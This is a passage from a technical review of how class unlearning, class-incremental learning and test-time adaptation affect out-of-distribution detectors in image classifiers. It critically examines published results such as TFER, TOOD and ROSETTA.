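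The improvement on iSUN probably has little to do with the choice of method. All three methods improved on it by 19 to 24 points after 20 classes were removed, and by much less after 10 were removed. A detector with fewer known classes has fewer classes that an unknown image could be mistaken for, which could explain the shared gain. The figures for the original network are also almost identical whichever classes are to be removed, which suggests that Peng and colleagues measured them once with all 100 classes. If so, some of TFER's improvement from 41.0% to 36.3% comes from comparing a 100-class detector with an 80-class one.

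TFER had a lower average FPR95 than random relabelling in all eight settings, by 0.1 to 5.0 points. The tables don't report variation between runs, and some of their figures look unreliable. With 10 classes removed, gradient ascent had an average FPR95 of 54.3% in the 25-epoch setting but 44.8% in the 50-epoch setting, although longer ascent should do more damage. In the 25-epoch table, gradient ascent's FPR95 values for 10 and 15 removed classes agree to within 0.1 points on all five datasets, which is unlikely for separate experiments.

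### Forgotten classes that were already unfamiliar

The next table shows how well the detector separated the 20 forgotten classes from the retained ones, again in the 50-epoch setting.

| Network | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.5% | 67.1% |
| Random relabelling | 90.8% | 45.8% |
| TFER | 91.9% | 41.5% |

Before removal, the network could still classify these classes, so a detector that stored their means should have had an AUROC near 50% for flagging them as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 84.9%, and about 87% in the experiments with fewer classes to remove. The detector therefore probably left out the forgotten classes' means even for the original network. Deleting those means, as in the fox example, accounts for most of the rise in AUROC above 50%, and TFER adds seven points.

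Gradient ascent lowered the AUROC, as expected if it pushes forgotten images towards retained classes, but FPR95 improved under every shortcut. The starting FPR95 of 85% is odd, because if the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 84.9% would correspond to an FPR95 of about 57%. The halving of FPR95 under TFER may therefore exaggerate the change.

Peng and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the retained means and covariance with the updated network, so recomputing them might undo some of the damage from gradient ascent.

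They say that the score uses "penultimate layer" features, which would normally come before the projection head. Updating only the head can't change those features, yet in another of their experiments, external FPR95 was 49.9% after such an update, compared with 41.0% for the original network. Either the detector's statistics differed between the two tests, or the score used features from inside the head.

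### A retraining baseline that stopped too early

A fully retrained network would show how familiar a forgotten class should look. Peng and colleagues retrained a network from scratch, but only for as many epochs as the unlearning methods ran. With 20 classes removed, it had an accuracy of 30.8% and an external FPR95 of 74.0%. In *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025), full retraining on CIFAR-100 without 20 classes reached about 80% accuracy.

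Accuracy also moved in opposite directions in the two papers. As the number of removed classes rose from 5 to 20, accuracy after full retraining rose from 78.6% to 80.4%, since fewer classes make an easier task, while accuracy after short retraining fell from 48.1% to 30.8%. The short retraining baseline has identical results in the 25-epoch and 50-epoch tables, even though its training time should have doubled. This baseline can't support the claim that retraining produces brittle boundaries.

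The running-time comparison may use a different retraining run. Peng and colleagues list 180 minutes for retraining and 9 for TFER, a gap that seems too large if both trained for the same number of epochs. *Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models* also limited retraining to the same number of epochs as its other methods, and acknowledged the severe underfitting that followed.

### What the two losses contribute

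Peng and colleagues also removed parts of TFER one at a time. The figures match their experiment with 10 forgotten classes and 50 epochs.

| Version | FPR95, forgotten classes | Retained accuracy | FPR95, external data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 83.5% | 74.5% | 41.0% |
| Full TFER | 39.2% | 74.9% | 40.0% |
| No repulsion loss | 84.5% | 74.2% | 48.4% |
| No anchoring loss | 54.5% | 74.8% | 40.9% |
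| Adapters in the last block only | 95.7% | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| Adapters in the projection head only | 54.6% | 72.8% | 49.9% |

The anchoring loss is meant to protect the retained classes and the boundary around them, but leaving it out changed external FPR95 by less than a point and accuracy by 0.1 points. The loss mainly made the forgotten classes easier to reject. Training with anchoring alone made external detection seven points worse than before the update, so repulsion appears to have protected the detector more than anchoring did.

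These experiments don't show whether repulsion itself is better than gradient ascent. Testing that would require running gradient ascent with the same adapters and anchoring loss. The shortcuts in the main comparison were also mild, as their retained accuracy shows, and a more severe update could do more harm to a detector. In *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, for example, random relabelling of 20 CIFAR-100 classes cut retained accuracy from 77.7% to 59.4%.

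### Two removals in a row

Deletion requests can arrive one after another, and a second update might undo the first. Peng and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-100 classes and then ten more. The table gives FPR95 for both groups after the second removal.

| Method | First ten classes | Second ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 62.2% | 68.7% |
| Random relabelling | 46.6% | 46.0% |
| TFER with one shared adapter | 84.0% | 73.2% |
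| TFER with a new adapter and an orthogonality loss | 42.1% | 41.2% |

When TFER used a shared adapter, the first ten classes became about as familiar as they had been before any removal. This did not happen with random relabelling. The TFER result contradicts the abstract's claim that the method resists forgetting its earlier updates "without complex additional constraints".

The version that worked freezes the first adapter, trains another one, and adds the loss

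L_orth = ‖(A_t − A_ref)ᵀ A_ref‖²

where A_t is the new adapter's matrix and A_ref stores the earlier one. The aim is to make the new change perpendicular to the old one. As printed, the formula does something else. Take r = 1, with A_ref = (1, 2) and a change of (a, b). The loss is then 5(a² + b²), which is zero only if nothing changes. The same is true for larger r whenever the rows of A_ref are independent. Multiplying in the other order, (A_t − A_ref)A_refᵀ, would give a + 2b, which allows the perpendicular change (2, −1). The code may use that order, but the published loss simply discourages A from changing.

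The test also changes two things at once, so the benefit could come entirely from having a separate adapter. Because it includes no external unknown data, it doesn't show whether repeated removals degrade the detector's boundary.

### Should a forgotten class look unknown?

Several other papers treat a forgotten class as unknown. *CLUE* (Sayyed, 2026) trains the updated network to treat forgotten inputs as out-of-distribution, without using retained data. *Source Models Leak What They Shouldn't* (2026) sets a more exact standard: after ideal unlearning, nobody could tell the forgotten class from classes the model had never seen.

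By that standard, a higher AUROC isn't always better. Never-learned classes can be hard to detect, as CIFAR-10 images were for the CIFAR-100 networks compared earlier. If a forgotten class has an AUROC of 92% while similar never-learned classes have 75%, its unusual distance is a sign that someone removed it. Checking this would require a properly retrained network.

Fang and colleagues computed residuals like ViM's, using the main directions of the retained features. Forgotten and retained images had similar residuals in the original network but clearly different ones after full retraining. This is some evidence that full retraining makes a removed class look less familiar, at least by this measure.

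Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, want the opposite result. They consider a service that releases its features to outsiders, who can train their own classifiers on them. On CIFAR-100, a simple classifier trained on a retrained network's features still recognised forgotten classes with 75.5% accuracy, compared with 4.6% on features from a randomly initialised network. When 20 classes were missing, a detector trained on labelled examples also separated them from the retained classes with an AUROC of 89.8%.

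ERASE-M hides a class by changing the features the network releases, without changing the network itself. It assigns each forgotten image to a random retained class, then shifts the features so that the images assigned to each class match that class's mean and covariance. The trained detector's AUROC fell to 50.4%. A Mahalanobis detector should fail too, because it relies on the same two statistics. The service's own classifier then confidently mislabels forgotten images.

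The right aim depends on why the class is being removed. A service that must hide a person's identity has reason to follow Cai and colleagues. A developer who removes a faulty class from a safety system would want the detector to flag inputs from that class.

### Other evidence on features and detection

Other studies of unlearning examine features in detail but mostly don't test detectors on unrelated inputs. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) finds that leading methods either badly degrade the features or change little except the last layer. These outcomes would affect a distance-based detector very differently. If only the last layer changes, the detector's stored means stay correct, as with linear probing, but the forgotten class's features also stay in the same place. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows that a model can stop predicting a class while its features still contain information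 about it.

In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) compared eight unlearning methods with full retraining after removing 20 CIFAR-100 classes. They froze each network's features and trained a new output layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. Accuracy was 90.3% with the retrained features, 84.4% after a version of gradient ascent that also trains on retained data, and 75.5% after random relabelling. Random relabelling had therefore lost information about images outside its training classes, which a detector might need. This is a reason to be cautious about its good results in *Don't Break the Boundary*, although classifying flowers isn't the same as detecting them as unknown.

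Dolgova and colleagues also show in a simple model that unlearning can require features the original network never had. A network trained on the full data learns an easy shortcut. Removing a small fraction ε of the data makes a different feature more useful, and a retrained network uses that feature instead. Random relabelling leaves the shortcut (1 − ε)/(2ε) times as strong as the new feature, or 4.5 times when ε is 10%. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but under some conditions takes nearly as long as retraining.

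Gradient ascent can also improve detection. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, used it to make a network forget unusual training images instead of whole classes. They disabled a small share of the network's weights and measured how far the training loss rose. They then fine-tuned the full network towards that loss, using ascent when its loss was below the target and ordinary training when it was above. With the energy score, average FPR95 fell from 42.7% to 33.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.5% to 74.1% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, however, AUROC didn't improve and accuracy fell from 74.9% to 64.6%. A variant that learns which weights to disable kept the original accuracy and lowered FPR95 to 72.2%.

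This result shows that raising the training loss by a controlled amount can leave known and unknown inputs distinguishable. It is not evidence about the effect of old statistics, because the energy score stores no class means.

A developer can also keep the detector out of the update. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) uses adapters to remove knowledge from a language model and separate detectors, built on RoBERTa, to recognise requests about the removed material. The detectors' stored statistics remain valid, as they do for the original model in GNOME.

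## Experiments on learning new classes in sequence

Developers also update models to add classes. In class-incremental learning, a model learns its classes in stages, called tasks, and must then recognise all of them without being told which task an input belongs to. A CIFAR-100 model might learn ten classes, then ten more, until it has learned all 100. At each stage the developer usually has many images of the new classes and few or none of the old ones, which makes it hard to refit the detector's statistics for the old classes.

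### Forgetting and replay

Training a network only on new classes can erase what it learned about the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Gupta and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 in ten stages. A model fine-tuned at every stage on all the data so far ended with 70.5% accuracy. A model trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, ended with 9.1%.

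Replay mixes a small store of old images into the training data. With 2,000 stored images, it reached 33.7%. iCaRL reached 44.3%. It combines replay with distillation, which trains the updated network to reproduce the old network's outputs, and it classifies images by the nearest class mean.

Forgetting also makes it harder to define a correct answer. *Continual Novelty Detection* (2021) raises the question of how a detector should treat data that the model has forgotten. If a network no longer recognises foxes, flagging a fox as unknown may be the safest response, but the benchmarks described here count it as an error.

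### Moving prototypes without the old images

An early repair for outdated prototypes comes from Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*. Semantic drift is the difference between a class's true mean in the updated network and its stored mean. Without old images, a developer can't compute it directly. The method estimates it from the new images, which can pass through the network both before and after the update:

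1. Compute the feature zᵢ of each new image before training on the new task.
2. Compute it again afterwards, and record the movement δᵢ.
3. For each old prototype μ_c, give every new image a weight that shrinks with its original distance from the prototype: wᵢ = exp(−‖zᵢ − μ_c‖² / 2σ²).
4. Move the prototype by the weighted average of the movements: μ_c ← μ_c + Σ wᵢδᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

For example, suppose σ is 0.3, one new image starts 0.3 from the prototype and moves by 0.1, and another starts 0.6 away and moves by 0.5 in the same direction. Their weights are 0.61 and 0.14, so the prototype moves by 0.17.

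Yu and colleagues tested the method on bird species and flowers, each learned in six stages. Their networks classify by the nearest prototype. The table gives final accuracy over all classes.

| Training | Prototypes | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Old | 37.4% | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuning | Moved | 49.3% | 35.3% |
| EWC | Old | 54.2% | 79.6% |
| EWC | Moved | 56.4% | 83.9% |
| Network frozen after the first task | Still correct | 50.3% | 76.9% |

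Moving the prototypes helped in both cases, but on flowers, limiting the drift with EWC helped far more than correcting it afterwards. Fine-tuning with moved prototypes did worse than not updating the network. Yu and colleagues compared the moved prototypes with the true class means and found that the method had corrected only part of the drift.

One reason is that the estimate copies movements from nearby points. *PTMs-TSCIL Pre-Trained Models Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) points out that this can misplace prototypes when an update rescales the features. Suppose an old prototype is at 1, the only new image is at 1.5, and an update doubles every feature. The image moves by 1.5, so the method moves the prototype by 1.5 as well, to 2.5, but its correct position is 2.

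*Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* (2024) instead uses the new images to learn a map from old features to new ones, then applies that map to the stored prototypes. A linear map would handle the doubling example correctly. But the new images determine the map only along directions in which their features vary, and an old class may differ from them in other directions.

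*Restoring Forgotten Knowledge in Non-Exemplar Class Incremental Learning through Test-Time Semantic Evolution* (2025) uses test inputs, which may include old classes, to estimate the drift. A detector using this method would need some protection, because unknown inputs could shift the prototypes towards themselves.

These methods aim to improve classification, which needs less accurate distances than detection does. A classifier is right as long as the correct prototype is the nearest, even if all the distances are too large. A detector compares the distance with a threshold, so small errors in many directions can add up and cause many false rejections. A Mahalanobis detector also needs an up-to-date covariance matrix. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) argues for correcting covariances as well as means.

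### A benchmark of 462 combinations

Gupta and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of detectors under class-incremental learning. They tested 15 learning methods with each of 14 detectors, and also tested six of those methods with each of three kinds of training designed to improve detection, for 462 combinations in total. After each stage, they treated the classes learned so far as known and the remaining classes as unknown. All the images came from CIFAR-100, so the unknown inputs were near-OOD.

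The Mahalanobis detector in this benchmark added statistics for each new task without recomputing those of earlier tasks. This procedure came from Lee and colleagues, who had used it on a network whose feature layers stayed fixed. In the benchmark, those layers usually changed at every stage, so the detector mixed statistics computed from old features with statistics computed from current ones.

The simplest scores, such as softmax confidence, the largest logit and energy, were the most reliable. The Mahalanobis distance was among the weakest in almost every setting. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to changes in the features, but they also cite earlier work in which the distance did well with a learning method that protects each task's important weights from being overwritten.

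Drift probably isn't the whole explanation, because the Mahalanobis distance often struggles with near-OOD inputs even on a network that never changes. The Mahalanobis detector was also weak on the model trained on all data so far, and it did 12% better with iCaRL than with that model. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the model trained on all data could also have drifted. Its weights changed at every stage, and Gupta and colleagues don't say that they refitted its old statistics. iCaRL's distillation may even have kept its features closer to their old positions.

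Softmax confidence provides another check because it stores no class means that could become outdated. The table shows its AUROC when the same 100 classes arrive in 5, 10 or 20 stages. BiC is a replay method that corrects the classifier's outputs for old and new classes. LwF uses distillation without stored images, and DynamicER adds new parts to the network for each task. The accuracy is an average over the stages.

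| Learning method | Accuracy, 10 stages | AUROC, 5 stages | AUROC, 10 stages | AUROC, 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data so far | 76.3% | 74.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| BiC | 62.0% | 68.0% | 64.7% | 62.7% |
| DynamicER | 59.6% | 63.9% | 58.3% | 54.0% |
| iCaRL | 57.7% | 67.7% | 62.8% | 56.1% |
| Replay | 54.4% | 67.2% | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| LwF | 45.6% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 56.7% |

The number of stages made almost no difference to detection when all the data was available, but with every other method in the table, more stages meant worse detection. Sequential learning can therefore harm even a detector that has no class means from earlier stages to refit. DynamicER had the lowest AUROC in every column, although its design leaves the earlier parts of the network unchanged and it classified much more accurately than LwF.

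A developer using replay could have refitted the Mahalanobis detector from the stored images. A ResNet-32 for CIFAR usually produces feature vectors of only 64 numbers, so 2,000 images are enough to estimate an invertible covariance matrix. But the network keeps training on those images, so their features may be less spread out than those of fresh images. Gupta and colleagues suggest looking for better ways to use the stored images but didn't test a full refit.

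### Does feature drift predict the loss of detection?

ElAraby and colleagues measure how detection changes over the whole sequence in *TOOD*. Their unknown images, such as house numbers and textures, belong to none of the tasks, so they remain unknown throughout. For each task, they define OOD forgetting as

D = (AUROC just after learning the task) − (AUROC after learning the last task)

Both figures measure how well a detector separates that task's images from the unknown ones. In one example, iCaRL learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. Its accuracy on the first two classes stayed high, but the AUROC of the energy score for those classes fell by 35 points.

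To measure feature drift, they use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. In its linear form, CKA first subtracts the average feature in each network. It then multiplies the features of every pair of inputs i and j together, which gives a similarity Kᵢⱼ in the old network and Lᵢⱼ in the new one:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs. CKA is 1 if the two networks have the same pattern of similarities, and ElAraby and colleagues define drift as 1 minus the average CKA.

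Across learning methods on CIFAR-10, drift correlated strongly with lost accuracy (r = 0.88, p < 0.001) but not significantly with OOD forgetting (r = 0.365, p = 0.27). The paper concludes that something other than drift causes most OOD forgetting. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. A p-value of 0.27 at this correlation implies only about 11 methods, which gives a 95% confidence interval for r of about −0.3 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a strong one.

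CKA also can't show whether old statistics are still usable. Rotating all features, multiplying them by the same number or adding a fixed vector leaves CKA at 1, but any of these changes can put every stored class mean in the wrong place. Low drift by this measure means a refitted detector would work with a similar arrangement of known inputs, but a detector with old statistics could still fail completely.

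### How much room the new classes take

In the theoretical example, a newly learned fox class hides a jackal, and a similar effect appears in real features. ElAraby and colleagues measured the distance from each house-number image to the nearest known feature as iCaRL learned CIFAR-10. The median fell by about 28%, from 2.20 after the first task to 1.59 after the fifth. CKA showed little drift in the old classes, so they attribute the decrease to manifold crowding.

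The distances could also have fallen because all the features shrank by 28%. CKA ignores overall scale, so it would not have shown this change. The features of known images would then also have moved closer together, and the unknown images would have been no harder to detect. Comparing the distances with those between known images would test this.

The number of known images may matter too. Adding points to a space tends to shorten the distance from any given location to the nearest point, even if the new points cover the same region as the old ones. If the comparison after the fifth task used five times as many known images as the one after the first, some of the drop could come from the larger sample.

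The measurement covers one learning method, one known dataset and one unknown dataset. ElAraby and colleagues also cite the Mahalanobis detector's weak results on CIFAR-10 as evidence of crowding. Its average AUROC ranged from 53.7% to 61.1% across the five learning methods, compared with 61.2% to 78.1% for the energy detector. But they don't say which images they used to fit the Mahalanobis detector or whether they refitted it after each task, so outdated class means could also have contributed to the weak results.

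### The confidence gap and its repair

ElAraby and colleagues identify a different problem with energy scores, which they call the confidence gap. As the network learns new classes, the logits of older classes shrink relative to those of newer ones. The old classes' logits can keep their order, so accuracy on those classes stays high, but their total size falls. Higher energy scores here mean more familiar images. In the iCaRL example, the average score of images from the first task fell from about 18 to 6, while the scores of unknown images stayed between 6 and 8.

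*OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested four learning methods with 15 detectors on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It found that models gave lower confidence to old classes than to new ones, and too much confidence to unknown inputs.

Shifting every score by the same amount wouldn't change AUROC, so TOOD corrects each task's scores separately:

1. Compute one energy score per task, using only the logits of the classes learned in that task: E_t(x) = log Σ exp(fₖ), where the sum covers the classes of task t.
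2. Use stored images from each task to find the typical value of that task's score.
3. Shift each score so that its typical value matches the newest task's. A second version also matches the spread.
4. Take the highest corrected score as the input's familiarity. By default, the method adds a bonus when this score is well above the second highest.

Suppose a model learned cats and dogs first and vehicles later. Known animals typically score 6 on the animal task, and known vehicles typically score 18 on the vehicle task. A dog scores 6 for animals and 2 for vehicles, while an unknown input scores 3 and 8. The ordinary energy score is about 6 for the dog and 8 for the unknown input, so the unknown input wrongly ranks as more familiar. TOOD adds 12 to every animal score. Leaving out its separate bonus, the dog then gets 18 and the unknown input gets 15, so the dog ranks as more familiar.

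The next table shows AUROC averaged over all stages on CIFAR-10, using the version that only shifts the scores. DER is another replay method, and WA rebalances the classifier's weights for old and new classes.

| Learning method | Energy | TOOD |
|---|---|---|
| DER | 61.2% | 69.3% |
| BiC | 67.2% | 71.6% |
| LwF | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| iCaRL | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| WA | 78.1% | 78.3% |

For iCaRL, ElAraby and colleagues report that TOOD recovered most of the 35 points lost on the first task, but the average over all tasks and stages rose by only 0.6. The first task may therefore be an unusually favourable example.

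In a single run on ImageNet with 100 tasks, the corrective shift raised AUROC from 59.2% to 65.2% for BiC but lowered it from 70.1% to 65.7% for WA. ElAraby and colleagues call WA's 4.4-point drop marginal, although BiC's gain was only 6 points. A developer would need to know how badly the scores had drifted before deciding whether to apply the shift.

Miao and colleagues correct the same bias by training an extra classifier on fixed features. They blend images of different new classes to imitate unknown inputs, and blend old images with new ones to get more examples of the old classes. When ElAraby and colleagues applied this method to iCaRL on CIFAR-10, the energy score's AUROC rose from 65.9% to 73.5%, in a single run. The features hadn't changed, so they still contained information about unknown inputs that the original classifier wasn't using. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell slightly, from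 58.1% to 57.7%.

### Why the same correction fails for distances

ElAraby and colleagues also applied TOOD's correction to distances from the nearest prototype, but AUROC fell by 0.76 points. They explain that shifting the scores can't restore space that new classes have taken up.

In the fox example, the jackal has a squared distance of 1 from the fox mean, while known foxes average 2. Shifting the distances for that task changes both values by the same amount, so the jackal still looks more familiar than a typical fox.

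A shift can help only if distances are systematically larger for some tasks than for others, as they might be when the stored means are outdated. The negative result suggests that such differences weren't the main problem in these tests. It doesn't show that crowding was the main problem, because the shift would also fail if the network had never separated the unknown images from the known ones.

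In a small simulation, ElAraby and colleagues tested the effects of score drift and feature overlap separately. When they added outputs to the classifier but kept the data fixed, TOOD recovered up to 5.1 points of average AUROC. When they forced the known classes to overlap, detection fell to chance and TOOD recovered almost nothing. The simulation confirms that TOOD can't repair lost separation, but real networks may not lose separation in the same way.

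### Older classes in a frozen encoder

Bias against old classes can appear even when most of the network never changes. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, froze the weights of a pre-trained vision transformer and stored no old images. For each task, they trained the classifier and a set of prompts, which are short learned vectors added to the transformer's input. The prompts can still change the features that reach the classifier, so freezing the transformer limits drift but does not rule it out.

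The experiments tested each old task separately against the classes due to arrive next. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the model was much more likely to mistake images from older tasks for unknown ones. The measure was FPR95, which resets the threshold for each test, so the errors reflect poorer separation between old and unknown classes and not just an outdated threshold.

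The classifier in this test was a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN). A linear classifier multiplies each number in the feature by one weight per class. The KAN first turns each number into several bell-shaped responses, centred on different values, and gives each response its own weight. Learning a new class mainly changes the weights for the values that occur in that class's features, which reduces forgetting.

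Udayangani and colleagues' remedy, TA-KAN, uses narrower bell-shaped functions for older tasks, so an input has to match an old class more closely to get a high score. With five tasks and the default setting, the widths rise from 0.5 for the oldest task to 1 for the newest. The model estimates which task an image belongs to by comparing the frozen encoder's output with learned vectors called keys. An additional step, called guidance, multiplies softmax confidence by the image's similarity to the closest key.

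The table shows results after 20 tasks on CUB-200, a set of 200 bird species. The nearest-mean classifier compares features with stored class means.

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61.7% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Nearest class mean | 81.4% | 76.3% | 76.4% |
| KAN | 75.2% | 81.9% | 59.7% |
| TA-KAN with guidance | 75.7% | 84.8% | 50.5% |

The nearest-mean classifier had the highest accuracy and the worst detection. A likely reason is that an unknown bird can lie almost as close to a known species' mean as that species' own images do. Severe drift is a less likely explanation. The method keeps no old images, so its means were presumably computed when each class arrived, but they still identified most birds correctly.

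Nearest-neighbour detection did even worse. Udayangani and colleagues tested it on the same birds using 1,000 stored images, only about five per species. Its FPR95 was 85.3%, compared with 53.5% for softmax confidence from the same model, though more stored images might have improved the result. Combining nearest-neighbour detection with the classifier's confidence gave an AUROC of 86.0%, barely above the 85.7% for confidence alone.

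The benefit of TA-KAN also depends on the data. On ImageNet-R with 20 tasks, it lowered the KAN's FPR95 from 44.0% to 42.6%, but the KAN's FPR95 had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across runs.

### Weighing drift, crowding and classifier bias

Refitting the detector's statistics can help with drift but not with crowding, and correcting classifier bias can help only scores that use the classifier's outputs. The most direct test of refitting would be to run the same distance-based detector on the same updated network, first with the old statistics and then with refitted ones. None of these studies reports that comparison.

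Classifier bias is the best-supported explanation for the problems with output-based scores. TOOD and the extra classifier both improved detection in some settings without changing the features, which wouldn't have been possible if the features had lost all the relevant information. The uneven gains suggest that bias is only part of the problem.

Classifier bias can't directly explain the poor results of the Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't use the classifier's outputs. Outdated statistics are a plausible cause in the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, who didn't update the earlier tasks' statistics as the features changed. The bird experiment suggests that stored means can remain useful for classification but work poorly for detection, at least when the encoder is frozen and the unknown classes are very similar to the known ones. Crowding could worsen either problem, but the size of its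 effect is uncertain because the only direct measurement comes from one small network.

Most of the experiments are small by current standards. Gupta and colleagues used only CIFAR-100, and the main results for TOOD come from the same kind of ResNet-32 on 32-by-32-pixel images. TOOD's ImageNet test had 100 tasks, but the models averaged only 27% to 31% accuracy, and the test didn't include the Mahalanobis distance. Udayangani and colleagues used a larger pre-trained transformer, but they updated only its prompts and classifier. In a large model whose encoder keeps training on new classes, the features could drift much more, or they could have enough unused space for crowding to matter less.

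## Experiments on adapting to unlabelled inputs after deployment

Fog, blur or a noisy camera can make a deployed classifier less accurate, and the developer may have no labelled pictures of the new conditions. Test-time adaptation updates the model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Unlike class-incremental learning, it keeps the known classes the same. But some inputs may belong to none of these classes, and without labels the method can easily learn from them as if they did.

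A simple and much-copied method, TENT, takes one training step per batch to make the model's predictions more confident. It does this by lowering their entropy:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. TENT changes only the scales and offsets in the network's normalisation layers and keeps the class weights fixed.

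### How confidence training pulls in unknown inputs

Suppose a network knows cats and dogs, with class weights of length 1 at 0 and 120 degrees on a circle. A fox arrives with a feature of length 1 at 50 degrees. A TENT step then works as follows:

1. The fox's logits are 0.64 for cat and 0.34 for dog, so the softmax gives 57% cat.
2. Lowering the entropy changes each logit in proportion to pₖ(log pₖ + H). This is positive for cat and negative for dog, so the step favours whichever class was already ahead.
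3. The network can rotate the feature towards the cat prototype or make it longer. Rotating it to 20 degrees gives 75% cat, and lengthening it to 5 gives 82%.
4. Every input passes through the same normalisation layers, so the step also changes the features of later cats, dogs and foxes.

Rotation raises the fox's cosine similarity to the cat prototype from 0.64 to 0.94, so a prototype-based detector is more likely to accept it. Lengthening leaves the similarity unchanged but raises the negative energy from 1.2 to 3.4, so an energy detector is more likely to accept it.

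Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that the main effect is to lengthen features. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions such as noise and snow, entropy minimisation steadily lengthened the features of both known and unknown images. A score that uses only direction isn't affected by this, but a plain Mahalanobis detector with old class means could fail.

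### Adaptation with more and more unknown inputs

*Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured the harm with an ImageNet classifier that was given 15 kinds of corruption in turn. The table shows TENT's results with the energy score, averaged over six unknown datasets. Without adaptation, accuracy was about 50% and AUROC about 68%.

| Unknown share of the stream | Accuracy on known images | AUROC |
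|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.1% | |
| 10% | 51.2% | 65.3% |
| 20% | 49.2% | 60.3% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 54.4% |
| 40% | 29.1% | 53.8% |
| 50% | 22.4% | 50.9% |

The averages make the decline look more gradual than it was, because TENT's accuracy either stayed fairly high or fell sharply depending on which dataset the unknown inputs came from. At 10% unknown inputs, accuracy was 17.2% with Places365 and between 57% and 59% with each of the other five datasets. At 50%, it ranged from 3.8% to 55.3%.

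Zhao and colleagues found that TENT's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 85.9% without unknown images to 79.4% when half the images were unknown, which was below the model's 81.7% without adaptation. On ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, the unknown images hardly affected TENT's accuracy.

### The ID-OOD tradeoff study

Some methods try to avoid this damage by first sorting each batch into known and unknown inputs. UniEnt lowers the entropy of predictions on inputs that look known and raises it on those that look unknown. This sorting is unreliable, however. Zhao and colleagues found that entropy and energy scores, even with the best possible threshold chosen using the true labels, sorted about 76% of images correctly on CIFAR-10-C and about 60% on Tiny-ImageNet-C, where guessing would give 50%. If a known image is sorted as unknown, raising the entropy lowers the classifier's confidence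 in a label that may have been correct.

Their method, ROSETTA, replaces the entropy increase with two other losses:

L = L_known + γ₁L_angle + γ₂L_norm

L_known lowers the entropy of inputs sorted as known and encourages the batch as a whole to use a variety of classes. L_angle is 1 minus the cosine similarity between such an input's feature and its class prototype, so it rewards rotation rather than length. L_norm shrinks the features of inputs sorted as unknown. The prototypes start as the classifier's weights and follow the batch mean m_c of the inputs assigned to each class:

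μ_c ← 0.995 μ_c + 0.005 m_c

This is the kind of moving average that CIDER uses in training, except that here there are no true labels. It moves slowly, taking about 140 batches to get halfway to a new position.

The table gives accuracy on known images, then the AUROC of the energy score. Half the images in each batch were unknown. In the two CIFAR tests these were images of house numbers, and in the ImageNet-C test they came from ImageNet-O, a set of objects outside ImageNet's classes. All images had the strongest level of corruption.

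| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7%, 77.9% | 53.3%, 60.6% | 28.2%, 49.6% |
| TENT | 79.4%, 65.4% | 54.7%, 65.0% | 45.8%, 51.3% |
| TENT with UniEnt | 84.3%, 92.3% | 59.1%, 89.3% | 47.5%, 56.3% |
| TENT with ROSETTA | 84.3%, 93.8% | 59.4%, 91.5% | 48.0%, 57.4% |

ROSETTA greatly improves on TENT but is only slightly better than UniEnt. On ImageNet-C, both methods raise accuracy by about 20 points, yet detection remains close to chance.

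The ablations show that some of the tradeoff remains. Adding L_norm raised AUROC by 8.1 points on CIFAR-10-C and 5.8 on CIFAR-100-C, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 and 1.7 points. Adding the prototype loss, L_angle, raised accuracy on both datasets. It also raised AUROC by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10-C, but barely changed it on CIFAR-100-C.

Zhao and colleagues also tested streams with no unknown images. On these, ROSETTA's accuracy was 1.8 points lower than TENT's on CIFAR-10-C and 1.1 points higher on ImageNet-C. With one unknown image for every five known ones, ROSETTA did slightly worse than UniEnt+, a variant of UniEnt, on a measure that combines accuracy and detection.

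### Uncertainty-aware prototypes

Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, try to sort the inputs more accurately. Their method, UAPA, combines two signals:

S(x) = λ S_proto(x) + (1 − λ) S_unc(x)

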